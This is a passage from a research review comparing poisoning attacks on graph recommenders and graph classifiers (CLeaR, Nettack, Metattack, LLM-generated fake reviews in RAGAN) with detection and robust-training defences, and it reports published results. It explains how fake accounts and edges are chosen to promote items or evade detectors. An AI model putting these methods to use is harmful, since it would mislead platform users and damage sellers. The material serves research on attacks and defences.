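| MovieLens-1M | Best of the eight | 0.25% | 0.41% | 0.72% | 0.36% |
| MovieLens-1M | CLeaR | 0.24% | 0.52% | 0.84% | 0.50% |

Under CLeaR, the target items reached two to seven times as many people through the contrastive models as through LightGCN. On DouBan, 28 fake accounts reached about 45 people through SimGCL and six or seven through LightGCN. The audiences were still small on MovieLens-1M, the other dense dataset, where no promoted film reached the average film's HR@50 of 1.43%. On Yelp, 317 fake accounts reached about six people through SGL and fewer than one through LightGCN.

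Yu, Chen and colleagues measured more even embeddings in SimGCL than in SGL, so SimGCL should be easier to attack if evenness is what helps the attacker. SimGCL was easier to attack with CLeaR on DouBan and MovieLens-1M, but harder on Epinions and Yelp.

Testing the two objectives separately also gives the theory only partial support. With SGL on DouBan, the spectral objective alone gave an HR@50 of 0.47%, the ranking objective alone 0.51%, and both together 1.01%, so adding the spectral objective seems to help. But alone it was hardly better than choosing items at random (0.38%). Across SGL, SimGCL and XSimGCL on DouBan and Epinions, the spectral objective alone beat random fake users in only three of six cases.

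The Epinions results are harder to interpret. Users there have fewer than seven interactions on average, so a fake user who kept to the limit couldn't interact with all ten target items, let alone any filler items. But the attacks differ mainly in their choice of filler items, and through SGL, CLeaR reached almost three times as many people as random fake users did, so the limit must not have worked as described.

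CLeaR's advantage was smaller in the 2025 tests. Wang, Gao and colleagues used the same DouBan data but larger embeddings, three layers instead of two, and a fixed set of ten unpopular targets. On DouBan, CLeaR's HR@50 in SGL was 0.30%, less than a third of the earlier figure, compared with 0.23% for random fake users. On Gowalla, CLeaR reached 0.19% and random fake users 0.10%.

### The 2026 comparison

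In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, Xie and colleagues tested CLeaR and other attacks on models including SGL and SimGCL. Unlike the earlier CLeaR tests, theirs used WRMF as the surrogate, five targets from the whole catalogue and top-20 lists. The table gives HR@20. "Best attack" is the highest result for each model, which always came from combining an existing attack with SharpAP.

| Dataset | Victim | No attack | CLeaR | Best attack | Gain in percentage points |
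|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | LightGCN | 4.17% | 4.84% | 6.63% | 2.46 |
| MovieLens-1M | SGL | 1.71% | 1.98% | 2.42% | 0.71 |
| MovieLens-1M | SimGCL | 1.52% | 2.17% | 2.44% | 0.92 |
| Gowalla | LightGCN | 0.99% | 1.74% | 2.14% | 1.15 |
| Gowalla | SGL | 0.97% | 1.72% | 1.94% | 0.97 |
| Gowalla | SimGCL | 1.10% | 1.38% | 1.62% | 0.52 |
| Amazon-Book | LightGCN | 0.158% | 0.181% | 0.207% | 0.050 |
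| Amazon-Book | SGL | 0.209% | 0.219% | 0.248% | 0.039 |
| Amazon-Book | SimGCL | 0.162% | 0.211% | 0.253% | 0.091 |

On MovieLens-1M and Gowalla, the attacker gained more users through LightGCN than through either contrastive model, but on Amazon-Book the attacker gained the most through SimGCL, about 48 users compared with 26 for LightGCN. The relative increases are closer together. On MovieLens-1M, the best attack raised the hit ratio by 59% for LightGCN, 42% for SGL and 61% for SimGCL.

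CLeaR also lost most of its advantage. Without SharpAP, it reached 1.98% of users against SGL on MovieLens-1M, compared with 1.96% for RevAdv, which has no spectral objective. On Gowalla, CLeaR did slightly better than RevAdv against SGL and slightly worse against SimGCL.

### What could explain the disagreement?

The choice of surrogate might explain why CLeaR did worse in the 2026 tests, because WRMF has no contrastive loss for the attack to exploit. But it doesn't explain why LightGCN looked so much safer in the earlier tests. In those tests, random fake users, which need no surrogate, reached about four to six times as many people on DouBan through the contrastive models as through LightGCN. Wang, Yin and colleagues also tested CLeaR with a separately trained LightGCN as the surrogate. The results on DouBan were 0.89% for SGL and 0.21% for LightGCN, almost the same ratio as with full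 access.

Both studies used 1% fake users, or 60 accounts on MovieLens-1M. Xie and colleagues kept only five-star ratings, which left about 70 interactions per film, while the earlier version of the dataset had about 165. The same 60 clicks on a target item were therefore a larger addition relative to real activity in the 2026 study. This might affect the models differently, but it's hard to see why it would reverse their order.

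Target choice looks like a better explanation. Contrastive learning makes models recommend popular items less, and about one in five of the 2026 targets would have come from the most popular fifth of the catalogue. The separate tests of popular and unpopular targets by Xie and colleagues on MovieLens-1M included SGL as well as LightGCN:

| Targets | Victim | No attack | CLeaR | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
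| Least popular 80% | LightGCN | 0.46% | 0.76% | 0.88% |
| Least popular 80% | SGL | 0.35% | 0.67% | 0.85% |
| Most popular 20% | LightGCN | 8.13% | 10.47% | 13.83% |
| Most popular 20% | SGL | 7.42% | 11.24% | 13.27% |

With unpopular targets, as in the earlier study, the best attack gained 0.50 percentage points in SGL and 0.42 in LightGCN. LightGCN was no longer the easier model to attack, but the difference was still small. On the earlier version of MovieLens-1M, by contrast, CLeaR had reached more than twice as many users in SGL as in LightGCN.

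The separate tests also conflict with the main 2026 results. The attacker gained slightly more against SGL than against LightGCN for both kinds of target, so mixing the targets should produce similar gains against the two models. In the mixed test, however, the gain against LightGCN was more than three times as large. Before any attack, SGL's hit ratio was 76% of LightGCN's for unpopular targets and 91% for popular ones, but only 41% in the mixed test. The choice of films may have caused this, since one very popular film can dominate a set of five. The large difference between LightGCN and SGL on MovieLens-1M is therefore weak evidence that contrastive learning protects a recommender.

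List length could matter if fake users often lift an item into the top 50 but not the top 20. The available figures cover only shorter lists. RevAdv raised LightGCN's hit ratio more than SGL's in both the top 10 (22% versus 18%) and the top 20 (18% versus 15%). Going from 20 to 50 might have a larger effect than going from 10 to 20.

None of these differences explains the two- to sevenfold gap between LightGCN and the contrastive models. Another possible explanation is unequal training. Yu, Chen and colleagues found that SimGCL performed best after 11 passes over the Yelp2018 data, when LightGCN still needed hundreds more. If a comparison stops all models early, LightGCN may not yet have learned much from the fake interactions and would look safer than it is. It isn't clear from the published settings whether this happened.

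A cleaner test would change only how evenly the embeddings are spread. Yu, Xia and colleagues showed that increasing XSimGCL's noise length ε spreads them more evenly, so researchers could attack the same model at several values of ε, using the same target items and fake users. If the spectral argument is right, the attacker's gain should rise with ε.

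## How do these attacks compare with attacks on classification graphs that have node features?

Several ideas in the attacks on LightGCN also appear in research on node classification, the task of sorting a graph's nodes into classes. In a citation network, for example, the model predicts the subjects of some papers from the known subjects of others, the citations between papers, and each paper's node features. These features are typically a row of 0s and 1s showing which words appear in the abstract.

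The standard model is the graph convolutional network, or GCN. With two layers, it computes the class probabilities

$$
Z=\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(\hat A\,\varphi(\hat A X W_1)\,W_2\bigr).
$$

X holds the features, W₁ and W₂ are trainable, φ replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The matrix Â is normalised like LightGCN's Ã, except that each node also counts as its own neighbour. LightGCN learns the vectors that nodes pass to each other, whereas a GCN starts with the features it is given, and retraining changes only how it uses them.

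### How Nettack picks its changes

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) introduced Nettack, which tries to make a classifier put one chosen paper in any wrong class by adding or deleting citations and words. The attacker normally sees the whole graph and the features, but plans the attack on a surrogate model.

The surrogate is a GCN without φ. The two weight matrices then merge into one matrix W, and the class scores are simply Â²XW. The score of target paper v for a class is therefore a weighted sum over the words of all papers up to two steps away. Nettack tries to increase

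$$
\mathcal L_s=\max_{c\neq c_{\text{old}}}\bigl[\hat A^2XW\bigr]_{vc}-\bigl[\hat A^2XW\bigr]_{vc_{\text{old}}} ,
$$

which is the best wrong class's lead over the correct one. If the correct class scores 2.0 and the best wrong class 1.2, the lead is −0.8. The attack succeeds on the surrogate when the lead rises above zero.

The search repeats three steps until the budget runs out:

1. For every permitted edge change, it calculates what the lead would be afterwards.
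2. It does the same for every permitted word change.
3. It makes the single best change, whether that is an edge or a word.

The second step is cheap because the surrogate is linear in the features. Adding word i to paper u changes the lead of class c by

$$
\bigl[\hat A^2\bigr]_{vu}\,\bigl(W_{ic}-W_{ic_{\text{old}}}\bigr) ,
$$

so a word matters more if it appears close to the target and separates the two classes well.

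Two further limits keep the changes inconspicuous. Nettack rejects any edge change that, according to a statistical test, would noticeably alter the distribution of neighbours per node. It can add a word only if that word is connected strongly enough to those already in the abstract, based on which words have appeared together in some paper. With this limit, the words it changed most often in neural-network papers included "probabilistic" and "bayesian", whereas without it they included "david", which had not appeared in any paper of that class.

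### What Nettack achieved

The budget was two more changes than the target paper had neighbours, because well-connected papers are harder to attack. After the changes, Zügner and colleagues retrained the victim model. The table gives the share of target papers that the victim still classified correctly in two citation networks, Cora-ML with 2,810 papers and Citeseer with 2,110:

| | Cora-ML, GCN | Cora-ML, DeepWalk | Citeseer, GCN | Citeseer, DeepWalk |
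|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90% | 82% | 88% | 71% |
| Random edges to papers of other classes | 61% | 46% | 60% | 38% |
| Nettack, changing only neighbours of the target | 67% | 59% | 62% | 48% |
| Nettack, changing the target itself | 1% | 2% | 2% | 1% |

DeepWalk learns an embedding for each node from random walks on the graph, much as a language model learns about words from sentences, and a simple classifier then uses the embeddings to predict each node's class. DeepWalk doesn't use node features, so the attack on it changed only edges, but it still made the classifier mislabel nearly every target paper.

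On the surrogate, edge changes also had a stronger effect than word changes. Combining both worked best and needed only about three changes. *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Wang, Li and Zhou, 2022) cites Nettack as showing that an attacker must change about 100 features to match the effect of changing five edges. That figure does not appear in the text of the Nettack paper, so it's safer to rely only on the finding that edge changes have the stronger effect.

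Adding an edge can change a paper's score more than changing a word. Suppose every paper has three neighbours and the network has no short loops. The target's own words then account for a quarter of the weight in its score, and changing one word affects only part of that quarter. A new citation to a paper in another field adds all the words of that paper and its three neighbours, which together make up about 20% of the new total weight. If each paper's words counted equally strongly for its own field, five such citations, which is also Nettack's budget for a paper with three neighbours, would be enough to change the target's class.

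### Lowering accuracy across the whole graph

Zügner and Günnemann designed Metattack to make a classifier worse on all the papers in a citation graph at once. It computes gradients through the training process, using almost the same linear surrogate as Nettack. The method could change features too, but they changed only edges.

The attacker does not know the correct classes of the unlabelled papers, so there is no direct way to measure the damage. One option is to increase the training loss on the labelled papers, on the assumption that a model that fits these badly will also do badly on others. The other is to predict the missing labels with the attacker's own model and increase the loss on those. If g is the estimated rise in loss when an entry a of the adjacency matrix increases, the score for changing that entry is

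$$
(1-2a)\,g .
$$

A missing edge (a = 0) gets a score of g and an existing edge (a = 1) gets −g, so the attacker can compare additions and deletions directly. Metattack makes the change with the highest score and then recalculates the scores. It never leaves a paper without neighbours.

Zügner and Günnemann reported that the attack could make GCNs "near-useless", and even worse than a simple baseline that ignores the citations. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) mentions an error rate of over 30% on Citeseer after Metattack changed 5% of the edges. That figure is hard to judge without the error rate before the attack. In a 2026 study, a GCN misclassified 31.6% of Citeseer papers with no attack.

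More recent results show less damage. In *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, Ma, Wang and Yan (2026) let Metattack change 20% of the edges. The accuracy of a retrained GCN with simple word features fell from 81.0% to 74.6% on Cora, and from 86.2% to 74.1% on PubMed, a network of papers about diabetes. These are serious losses for a classifier, but the GCN still classified about three quarters of the papers correctly.

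### Writing the features of a new node

In graph injection, the attacker adds new nodes and leaves existing ones unchanged, as an attacker with fake users does in a recommender. *GANI* (2022) uses injection to poison a whole graph and tests the attack on retrained classifiers. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (Lan and Yuan, 2026) presents TIRBA, which attacks an already trained model by adding a single node with a single edge to the graph.

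In TIRBA, the attacker doesn't know how the victim model works but can query it for class probabilities. TIRBA first finds the second most likely class for the target node and averages the features of known nodes in that class. A neural network uses this average as a guide to generate features for a new node. TIRBA then connects the new node to the target, queries the model again, and learns from how much the prediction has changed.

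When the injected node has only one edge, which must go to the target, the attacker can choose only the node's features. Choosing them raised the GCN's error rate from 19.8% to 63.8% on Cora and from 23.7% to 88.8% on PubMed, while a random injected node raised it to 23.7% on Cora and 62.8% on PubMed. However, TIRBA's features can take any value between 0 and 1, while a real abstract either contains a word or doesn't. Someone would also have to write a believable paper containing those words.

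A fake user in LightGCN can't do anything similar, because the attacker can influence the account's embedding only through its interactions.

### One label against a whole ranking

Wang, Liu and Shen describe three ways in which graph recommenders differ from graph classifiers. To fool a classifier, an attacker may need to change the result for only one node, but to promote an item, they have to change rankings for many users. Recommenders also usually have no node features to alter. Classification graphs are often small, while recommendation graphs are large and bipartite, so attacks on recommenders have to limit their memory use.

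The difference in goals has the clearest effect on the results. Cora has seven classes, and Nettack succeeds if the target paper ends up in any of the six wrong ones. On Gowalla, a promotion attack has to get one particular item into a 50-item list, which holds about 0.12% of the catalogue, and it has to do this separately for each of 29,858 users.

The budgets, by contrast, can be similar. Nettack may make slightly more changes than the target paper has neighbours, and the voucher attack by Wang, Liu and Shen could roughly double an item's interactions. Nettack fooled the retrained GCN on about 99% of its targets, while the voucher attack reached only 0.39% of users even before retraining. These percentages measure different things, so they do not show that LightGCN is hundreds of times more robust than the GCN. Attacks on a single user's ranking, such as the 2023 attack that changes the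 user's own history, are much more comparable to Nettack.

Promotion attacks also resemble the weaker, indirect version of Nettack, which changes only the target's neighbours. The attacker can give the promoted item new interactions but does not alter the histories of the users counted in the hit ratio. On Cora-ML, indirect Nettack left 67% of the target papers correctly classified, which made it less effective than attaching random edges directly to the target.

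Graph size is mostly a computing problem. Cora-ML has about 3.9 million pairs of papers, while Gowalla has 1.2 billion user-item pairs. The two-sided structure rules out about half of all possible pairs, because two users or two items cannot share an edge. Wang, Liu and Shen reduced the number much further by considering only the target item's column. Size also remains a problem for attacks on classifiers. In 2026, Ma and colleagues cut two large graphs to about 12,000 and 13,000 nodes so that the attacks would run efficiently.

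### Are recommenders harder to attack because they have no features?

Wang, Liu and Shen argue that having only interaction data puts an attacker at a disadvantage, because changing node features makes an attack on a classifier stronger. Results from Nettack suggest that an attacker who can still change edges loses fairly little by leaving features alone. Ma and colleagues also found changes to text much less effective than changes to edges. With simple word features, the strongest of their three text attacks lowered accuracy by at most 7.9% of its original value, compared with up to 15.5% for Metattack.

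That comparison isn't entirely fair to feature attacks. Metattack changed a fifth of all edges, while the text attacks changed only the papers used for training, a tenth of all papers. The text attacks were also designed to preserve the original meaning. An attacker who can choose any words, as in graph injection, can do more.

Features can also protect a model. If an attacker adds false citations to a paper on neural networks, the model can still use the paper's abstract to identify its topic. Ma and colleagues tested how much this helps by replacing simple word features with richer ones. Two of their methods, KEA and TAPE, use GPT-3.5 to extract key terms from each text or explain it, and a smaller language model turns the results into vectors. A third uses an embedding model from OpenAI. The table shows a GCN's accuracy on the target papers before and after Nettack changed five edges per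 paper. The "before" values were calculated from the reported accuracy and relative drop.

| Features | Cora, before | Cora, after | PubMed, before | PubMed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple word features | 85.5% | 58.2% | 89.5% | 70.9% |
| KEA | 85.1% | 67.6% | 90.3% | 80.2% |
| TAPE | 83.1% | 65.4% | 90.3% | 84.8% |
| OpenAI embeddings | 89.6% | 61.1% | 90.0% | 79.0% |

On PubMed, the GCN was about equally accurate with all four kinds of features before the attack, but it lost 19 percentage points with simple features and only 6 with TAPE. But on Cora, the model with OpenAI embeddings lost slightly more than the one with simple features. The attack also used the same changed graph for every type of feature, so some models may have done better because the changed edges were less suited to attacking them.

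The type of GNN also affects how much damage an attack does. GraphSAGE, which keeps each node's own features separate from the average of its neighbours, lost 7% of its accuracy on PubMed with simple features, compared with 21% for the GCN. LightGCN also includes each node's own embedding in its final average, but it learns that embedding from the same interactions that the attacker has changed.

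This study varies the quality of the features but never removes them, and none of these studies trains the same kind of classifier on the same graph with and without features. The nearest comparison is in the Nettack experiments, between GCN and DeepWalk, which doesn't use node features. Random edges are the fairest test because the attacker did not choose them to suit either model. On Cora-ML, they reduced the GCN's accuracy by about a third and DeepWalk's by 44%. On Citeseer, the reductions were 32% and 46%. On a third graph, of political blogs, the GCN lost more. The two models also differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that features help.

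### Attacks designed for graphs without features

Other attacks on classifiers don't use node features. Bojchevski and Günnemann attacked DeepWalk directly in 2018. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, they used an approximate search to find the changed graph that would maximize DeepWalk's loss after training. This damages the embeddings in general, so it also harms any later task that uses them, such as predicting missing edges.

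Wang and Gong (2019), in *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure*, studied fraud detection in social networks. Their main victim gives known fraudsters a positive score, known normal users a negative score and everyone else zero. It then spreads the scores through the network by solving

$$
p=q+wAp ,
$$

where q contains the starting scores, p the final ones and w is the weight of an edge. An account counts as fraudulent unless its final score is negative. Fraudsters who want to escape detection can therefore connect to normal users and drop their connections to each other.

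The attacker wanted to hide 100 fraudulent accounts and could change up to 20 edges for each. On a Facebook friendship graph with artificial fraudsters, the share that the detector missed rose from 0 to 94% when the accounts were close together in the graph. Wang and Gong then tried the same edge changes on other methods and compared them with Nettack's:

| Victim | No attack | Nettack | Wang and Gong's attack |
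|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 5% | 64% | 54% |
| LINE | 1% | 58% | 85% |
| The main victim | 0 | 22% | 94% |

LINE learns an embedding for each node from its edges and uses no features, so it is the most similar of the three to LightGCN. The same changes raised the share missed from 4% to 71% with DeepWalk. Each attack worked best on the kind of model it was designed for, as often happens in attacks on recommenders when the surrogate and the victim differ. Nettack took nine hours, while Wang and Gong's attack took ten seconds.

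These results support Wang, Liu and Shen's claim for fake users but not for edge changes. A new node is much more useful to an attacker who can choose its features. An attacker who changes edges between existing nodes loses a fairly weak tool when there are no features, and the model probably loses some of its protection too.

### What carries over to recommenders

The most useful technique that the two fields share is the fast update for two-layer models, which the 2023 attack on individual users' rankings applies to LightGCN. Leaving out the case where u and v are the same node, Nettack's two-layer surrogate uses

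$$
\bigl[\hat A^2\bigr]_{uv}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_ud_v}}\left(\frac{a_{uv}}{d_u}+\frac{a_{uv}}{d_v}+\sum_k\frac{a_{uk}a_{kv}}{d_k}\right),
$$

where the a's are entries of the adjacency matrix and each degree d includes the node itself. Suppose the attacker adds an edge between nodes m and n. In the sum over k, only the terms for m and n change, so Nettack can replace these two, correct the degrees, and leave everything else as it was.

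LightGCN does not treat a node as its own neighbour, so the first two terms disappear. In a bipartite graph, two steps from a user always lead to a user, so the squared matrix describes how users influence users and items influence items.

Greedy search also carries over, because gradients can be unreliable in both settings. Zügner and colleagues plotted the gradient for each possible edge against the actual change in the loss, and found that the gradient was often a poor guide and sometimes had the wrong sign. The 2023 attack on LightGCN likewise did better by testing each edge than by following gradients. Testing each edge is practical when the attacker changes one user's edges, but much slower when the attack has to plan hundreds of complete profiles.

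Attacks on node classifiers can also work when the attacker sees only part of the graph. Nettack still had a strong effect when the attacker saw only the 10% of Cora-ML closest to the target paper. When the attacker could change only the target's neighbours, they needed to see about 75% of the graph. A seller promoting an item to a whole platform can't focus on a small neighbourhood in this way, because the people they want to reach may be anywhere in the graph.

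Attacks that learn from repeated queries are harder to transfer to recommenders. Wang, Li and Zhou's attack changes a few of a paper's citations, queries the classifier for new probabilities, and uses them to choose the next attempt. With 50 queries, it made a GCN misclassify more than 80% of the target papers. Fake users have no effect on LightGCN until it is next retrained, so on a platform that retrains weekly, 50 attempts would take almost a year.

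### What does not carry over

Nettack's rule about words has no equivalent in a recommender that stores only interactions. Its degree-distribution test could still apply, but it would not stop a seller with a dozen vouchers, because twelve more interactions barely change the distribution across Gowalla's 40,981 items. Attackers who create fake users instead try to make each user's history look real.

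Without node features, the platform also has one fewer way to check its data. The owner of a citation network can compare abstracts and distrust a citation between papers that share no words, because the abstracts are still reliable if the attacker has changed only citations. A platform that uses LightGCN can compare embeddings, as some defences do, but those embeddings were trained partly on the false interactions.

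### Recommenders that read reviews

Some recommenders use text as well as interactions. DeepCoNN, for example, learns about users from the reviews they write and about items from the reviews they receive. An attacker can then use fake accounts' ratings to connect an item to other products, and their reviews to change the model's representation of it. A review that praises a lamp for family camping trips could bring the lamp's representation closer to those of people who write about such trips, even if none of them has bought anything the fake account bought.

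*Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack of this kind called RAGAN. It first generates the fake users' ratings. A large language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, then writes a review to match each rating, using example reviews and a style instruction, such as to write like someone who cares about price. RAGAN also trains a surrogate recommender that takes reviews as input and a detector for fake users. It then adjusts the generator to promote the target item on the surrogate while making the profiles harder to detect.

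The attacker needs some of the interaction data, the reviews, and public information about the items, but no knowledge of the victim model. These are the HR@10 values with 3% fake users on two sets of Amazon reviews and a sample from Yelp:

| Victim | Attack | Musical instruments | Automotive | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | Best attack with ratings only | 15.1% | 11.0% | 6.0% |
| LightGCN | RAGAN | 25.7% | 21.5% | 13.1% |
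| WRMF | RAGAN | 63.1% | 31.9% | 24.9% |
| DeepCoNN | RAGAN | 56.2% | 46.2% | 26.0% |

The datasets are very small, which helps the attacker. The musical instruments data have 1,429 users and 900 items, with about 11 interactions per item. A 3% budget allows 43 fake accounts. If all of them rate the target item, they add almost four times as many interactions as an average item has.

LightGCN and WRMF don't use review text, so the fake reviews cannot have affected them directly. RAGAN's advantage over the other attacks on LightGCN must come from its choice of items and ratings. The reviews may have helped with that choice, because the surrogate that guides the generator takes them as input. When Yang and colleagues left out the example reviews, which made the generated text worse, the hit ratio for LightGCN on musical instruments fell from 25.7% to 19.7%.

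DeepCoNN was about twice as easy to manipulate as LightGCN on all three datasets, so using text did not protect it. WRMF, which uses no text, was about as vulnerable as DeepCoNN on Yelp and more vulnerable on musical instruments. On the musical instruments dataset, seven fake accounts raised the share of DeepCoNN's users with the target in their top 10 from zero to 33%.

It isn't clear how much of this effect comes from the reviews, because Yang and colleagues did not test any ratings-only attack on DeepCoNN. When they ran RAGAN without the example reviews, the share of users it reached with 43 fake accounts fell from 56.2% to 40.6%. Better reviews therefore seem to make a considerable difference, although the change in text may also have affected which ratings the attack chose.

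## How far can detection and robust training limit the attacks?

The most direct defence is to find the fake accounts and delete them before training. The designers of the 2018 attack on random-walk recommenders tested how well this works against their own fake users. They described each user by five statistics, most of which measure how far the user's ratings lie from each item's average. They then trained a classifier on 150 real and 150 fake users, and it labelled everyone else by comparison with the most similar examples. With randomly chosen target items, the results were:

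| | MovieLens, 1% fake users | MovieLens, 5% | Amazon, 1% | Amazon, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake users missed | 39% | 42% | 22% | 50% |
| Real users wrongly flagged | 4.7% | 4.9% | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| HR@10 without detection | 0.69% | 1.68% | 6.25% | 29.66% |
| HR@10 after deleting flagged users | 0.24% | 1.09% | 1.97% | 17.88% |

Detection cut the attacker's audience by about two thirds at the smaller budget and by 35% to 40% at the larger one. But because real users vastly outnumber fake ones, even a detector with a low error rate flags many real users by mistake. On Amazon with a 1% budget, the platform would delete about 40 fake accounts and 370 real ones. The real customers would then get only general recommendations, such as lists of popular items.

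The test also favoured the platform, because the platform trained its classifier on examples of the same attack it faced. All five statistics depend on star ratings, so they would be the same for everyone on a site that records only clicks.

### Giving suspicious users less weight

A platform can also keep suspicious accounts and reduce their influence. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *GCN-Based User Representation Learning for Unifying Robust Recommendation and Fraudster Detection*, designed GraphRfi, which learns to recommend and to detect fraud at the same time. One part is a graph network that predicts ratings. The other is a set of five small decision trees, built so that gradients can train them, which estimates the probability $P_u$ that user u is genuine. This probability is the user's weight in the rating loss:

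$$
\mathcal L_{\text{rating}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal E|}\sum_{(u,i)}P_u\,(\hat r_{ui}-r_{ui})^2 ,
$$

where |𝓔| is the number of ratings. If the trees give a user a 10% chance of being genuine, that user's ratings count a tenth as much as those of a fully trusted user. The trees in turn receive each user's average prediction error, because Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues expect genuine users to be more predictable.

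GraphRfi needs more than interaction data. It starts from user features such as username length, review sentiment and the number of helpful votes received. It also needs users already labelled as genuine or fraudulent.

In tests where 30% of users were fraudsters, GraphRfi found 99% of them on both Yelp and Amazon's film and TV section. The Amazon result is weak evidence, because the researchers labelled users by their share of helpful votes, and that share was also one of the model's features. The Yelp test was fairer because its labels came from the site's own filter for fake reviews.

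Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues measured robustness by the error in predicted ratings. On Yelp, GraphRfi's error was 0.8% lower than matrix factorisation's without fraudsters in the training data, and 15.5% lower with all of them included. Fraud therefore harmed GraphRfi's predictions less overall than matrix factorisation's, but a model can predict most ratings well and still recommend one promoted item too widely.

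### What happens when the labels are wrong

A platform usually doesn't know exactly which accounts are fake. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection*, Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2022) tested GraphRfi with more realistic labels. They added fake users and labelled 30% of them correctly and the rest as normal. As training went on, GraphRfi learned the wrong labels along with the correct ones. It rated the mislabelled accounts as less and less likely to be fake, until it treated them almost like real users.

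Their own system, PDR, treats each label as evidence that could be wrong. It works as follows:

1. A user labelled normal starts with a 20% probability of being fake, and a user labelled fake starts with 99%.
2. A neural network estimates the probability $q_u$ that the user is fake, using the user's embedding and these starting values.
3. The user's ratings get a weight of $1-q_u$ in the recommender's training.
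4. When the network is confident, PDR moves the starting value $p_u$ a little towards the network's estimate.

For a high estimate, the update in the last step is

$$
p_u\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,p_u+\alpha\,q_u ,
$$

with α = 0.05. If $p_u$ is 0.20 and the network's estimate is 0.90, the new value is 0.235. Repeated updates can gradually overturn a wrong label.

Lai, Zhu and colleagues tested PDR against MetaC, a strong attack in which the attacker knows all the data and the recommendation algorithm. They measured HR@10 for five random target items in a matrix factorisation recommender. YelpCHI contains reviews of 201 restaurants and hotels in Chicago.

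| | YelpCHI, 1% fake users | YelpCHI, 2% | Amazon films, 1% | Amazon films, 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 21.4% | 21.4% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Attack, no defence | 70.1% | 88.0% | 60.6% | 92.3% |
| Detector that trusts the labels | 33.9% | 40.1% | 56.3% | 62.4% |
| PDR | 30.9% | 36.4% | 53.9% | 55.7% |

With 1% fake users, PDR removed about 80% of the attacker's gain on YelpCHI but only 16% on the Amazon data. Most of the benefit on YelpCHI came from having a detector at all, since the version that treated the labels as correct did nearly as well. PDR also gave the best protection when Lai, Zhu and colleagues added it to GraphRfi.

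Deleting the 30% of fake users whom the platform had already identified sometimes helped GraphRfi no more than doing nothing, because its detector lost examples from which it could learn to recognise the others.

The word "adaptive" in the paper's title describes the detector. The attacker planned the attack against a recommender without PDR, so these results don't show how well PDR would work against an attacker who knew about it. PDR also had many labels to learn from, because about a fifth of YelpCHI's original users had posted reviews marked as fake.

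### Finding fake users without labels

Mu and colleagues designed Trust-GRS for platforms that have only interaction data. They noticed that when LightGCN trains on poisoned data, the loss falls faster for fake users than for real ones, and they suspect this is because fake users are few and have similar histories. GraphRfi relies on the opposite assumption, that fake users are harder to predict. Both could be right in their own settings, because random star ratings are hard to predict, whereas a click pattern that many accounts share is easy to learn.

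A low loss doesn't identify every fake user. In a trial on the DouBan data, fake users made up all of the 0.5% with the lowest loss but only 65% of the lowest 10%. When Mu and colleagues simply deleted the data with the lowest loss, enough fake users survived to keep the target items in people's lists, and recommendations became up to 41% less accurate. Trust-GRS therefore uses the most suspicious users only as a starting point:

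1. After five passes over the data, it selects the 0.5% of users with the lowest loss.
2. It ranks these users' items with a version of PageRank, the algorithm that Google first used to rank web pages by their links. Items that many of the selected users share come out on top.
3. It rescales the results to run from 0 to 1 and treats them as the probability $P_i$ that item i is a target. All other items get 0.
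4. It gives every user on the platform the average probability of the items in their history.
5. It trains the recommender with each message multiplied by one minus the sender's probability of being fake.

A threshold, normally 0.6, turns higher item probabilities into 1 and lower ones into 0.

This procedure acts mainly on items. Suppose a fake user has clicked five target items and 30 ordinary ones. Even if Trust-GRS identifies all five targets, the user's probability of being fake is only 5/35, or 14%, so the account's messages keep 86% of their weight. The target items have a probability of 1 and send no messages. A genuine product among the suspected items would lose its influence in the same way.

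For models with contrastive learning, Trust-GRS also changes how strongly training separates two nodes. It multiplies their similarity in the contrastive loss by

$$
(1-P_1)(1-P_2)+\beta\,|P_1-P_2| ,
$$

with β = 10. The factor is 1 for two genuine nodes and 10 for a genuine node and a fake one, so training pushes fake nodes away from real ones much harder.

Mu and colleagues tested 12 attacks on three datasets, with 5% fake users and five unpopular target items. Trust-GRS reduced HR@50 to zero in every case. The table shows the results for CLeaR, one of the strongest attacks, on MovieLens-1M. Degree-SAD is an older detector that uses the popularity of the items a user has chosen.

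| Victim | No defence | Degree-SAD | Trust-GRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | 0.29% | 0.16% | 0 |
| SGL | 3.7% | 3.2% | 0 |
| SimGCL | 9.5% | 7.2% | 0 |
| XSimGCL | 9.0% | 4.5% | 0 |

LightGCN looks much safer than the contrastive models here, but every model was trained for only 30 passes over the data, which may be too few for LightGCN.

The target items were in nobody's recommendation list before the attack, so zero was the correct result in these tests. The tests don't cover an item that some users genuinely like and an attacker also promotes. If Trust-GRS suppressed such an item completely, those users would lose a recommendation they wanted. A seller might even get a competitor's product suppressed by deliberately promoting it in a way the platform would detect.

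Lowering the threshold also involves a trade-off, because it blocks more of the attack but treats more real data as fake. On MovieLens-1M, CLeaR still reached 0.22% of LightGCN's users without a threshold, 0.09% at a threshold of 0.8, and none at 0.6. Lowering the threshold further made recommendations under CLeaR up to 31% worse. When the data contained no fake users, Trust-GRS had little effect on accuracy.

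None of the 12 attackers tried to avoid this defence, and Mu and colleagues leave attacks that hide the difference between real and fake users for future work. Newer attacks already produce accounts that resemble real users more closely. In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*'s plots of LightGCN's embeddings, RevAdv's fake users formed tight clusters, while those of the 2026 attack were spread out among real users. A defence that looks for groups of similar accounts would have less evidence to use.

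### Looking for unusual items

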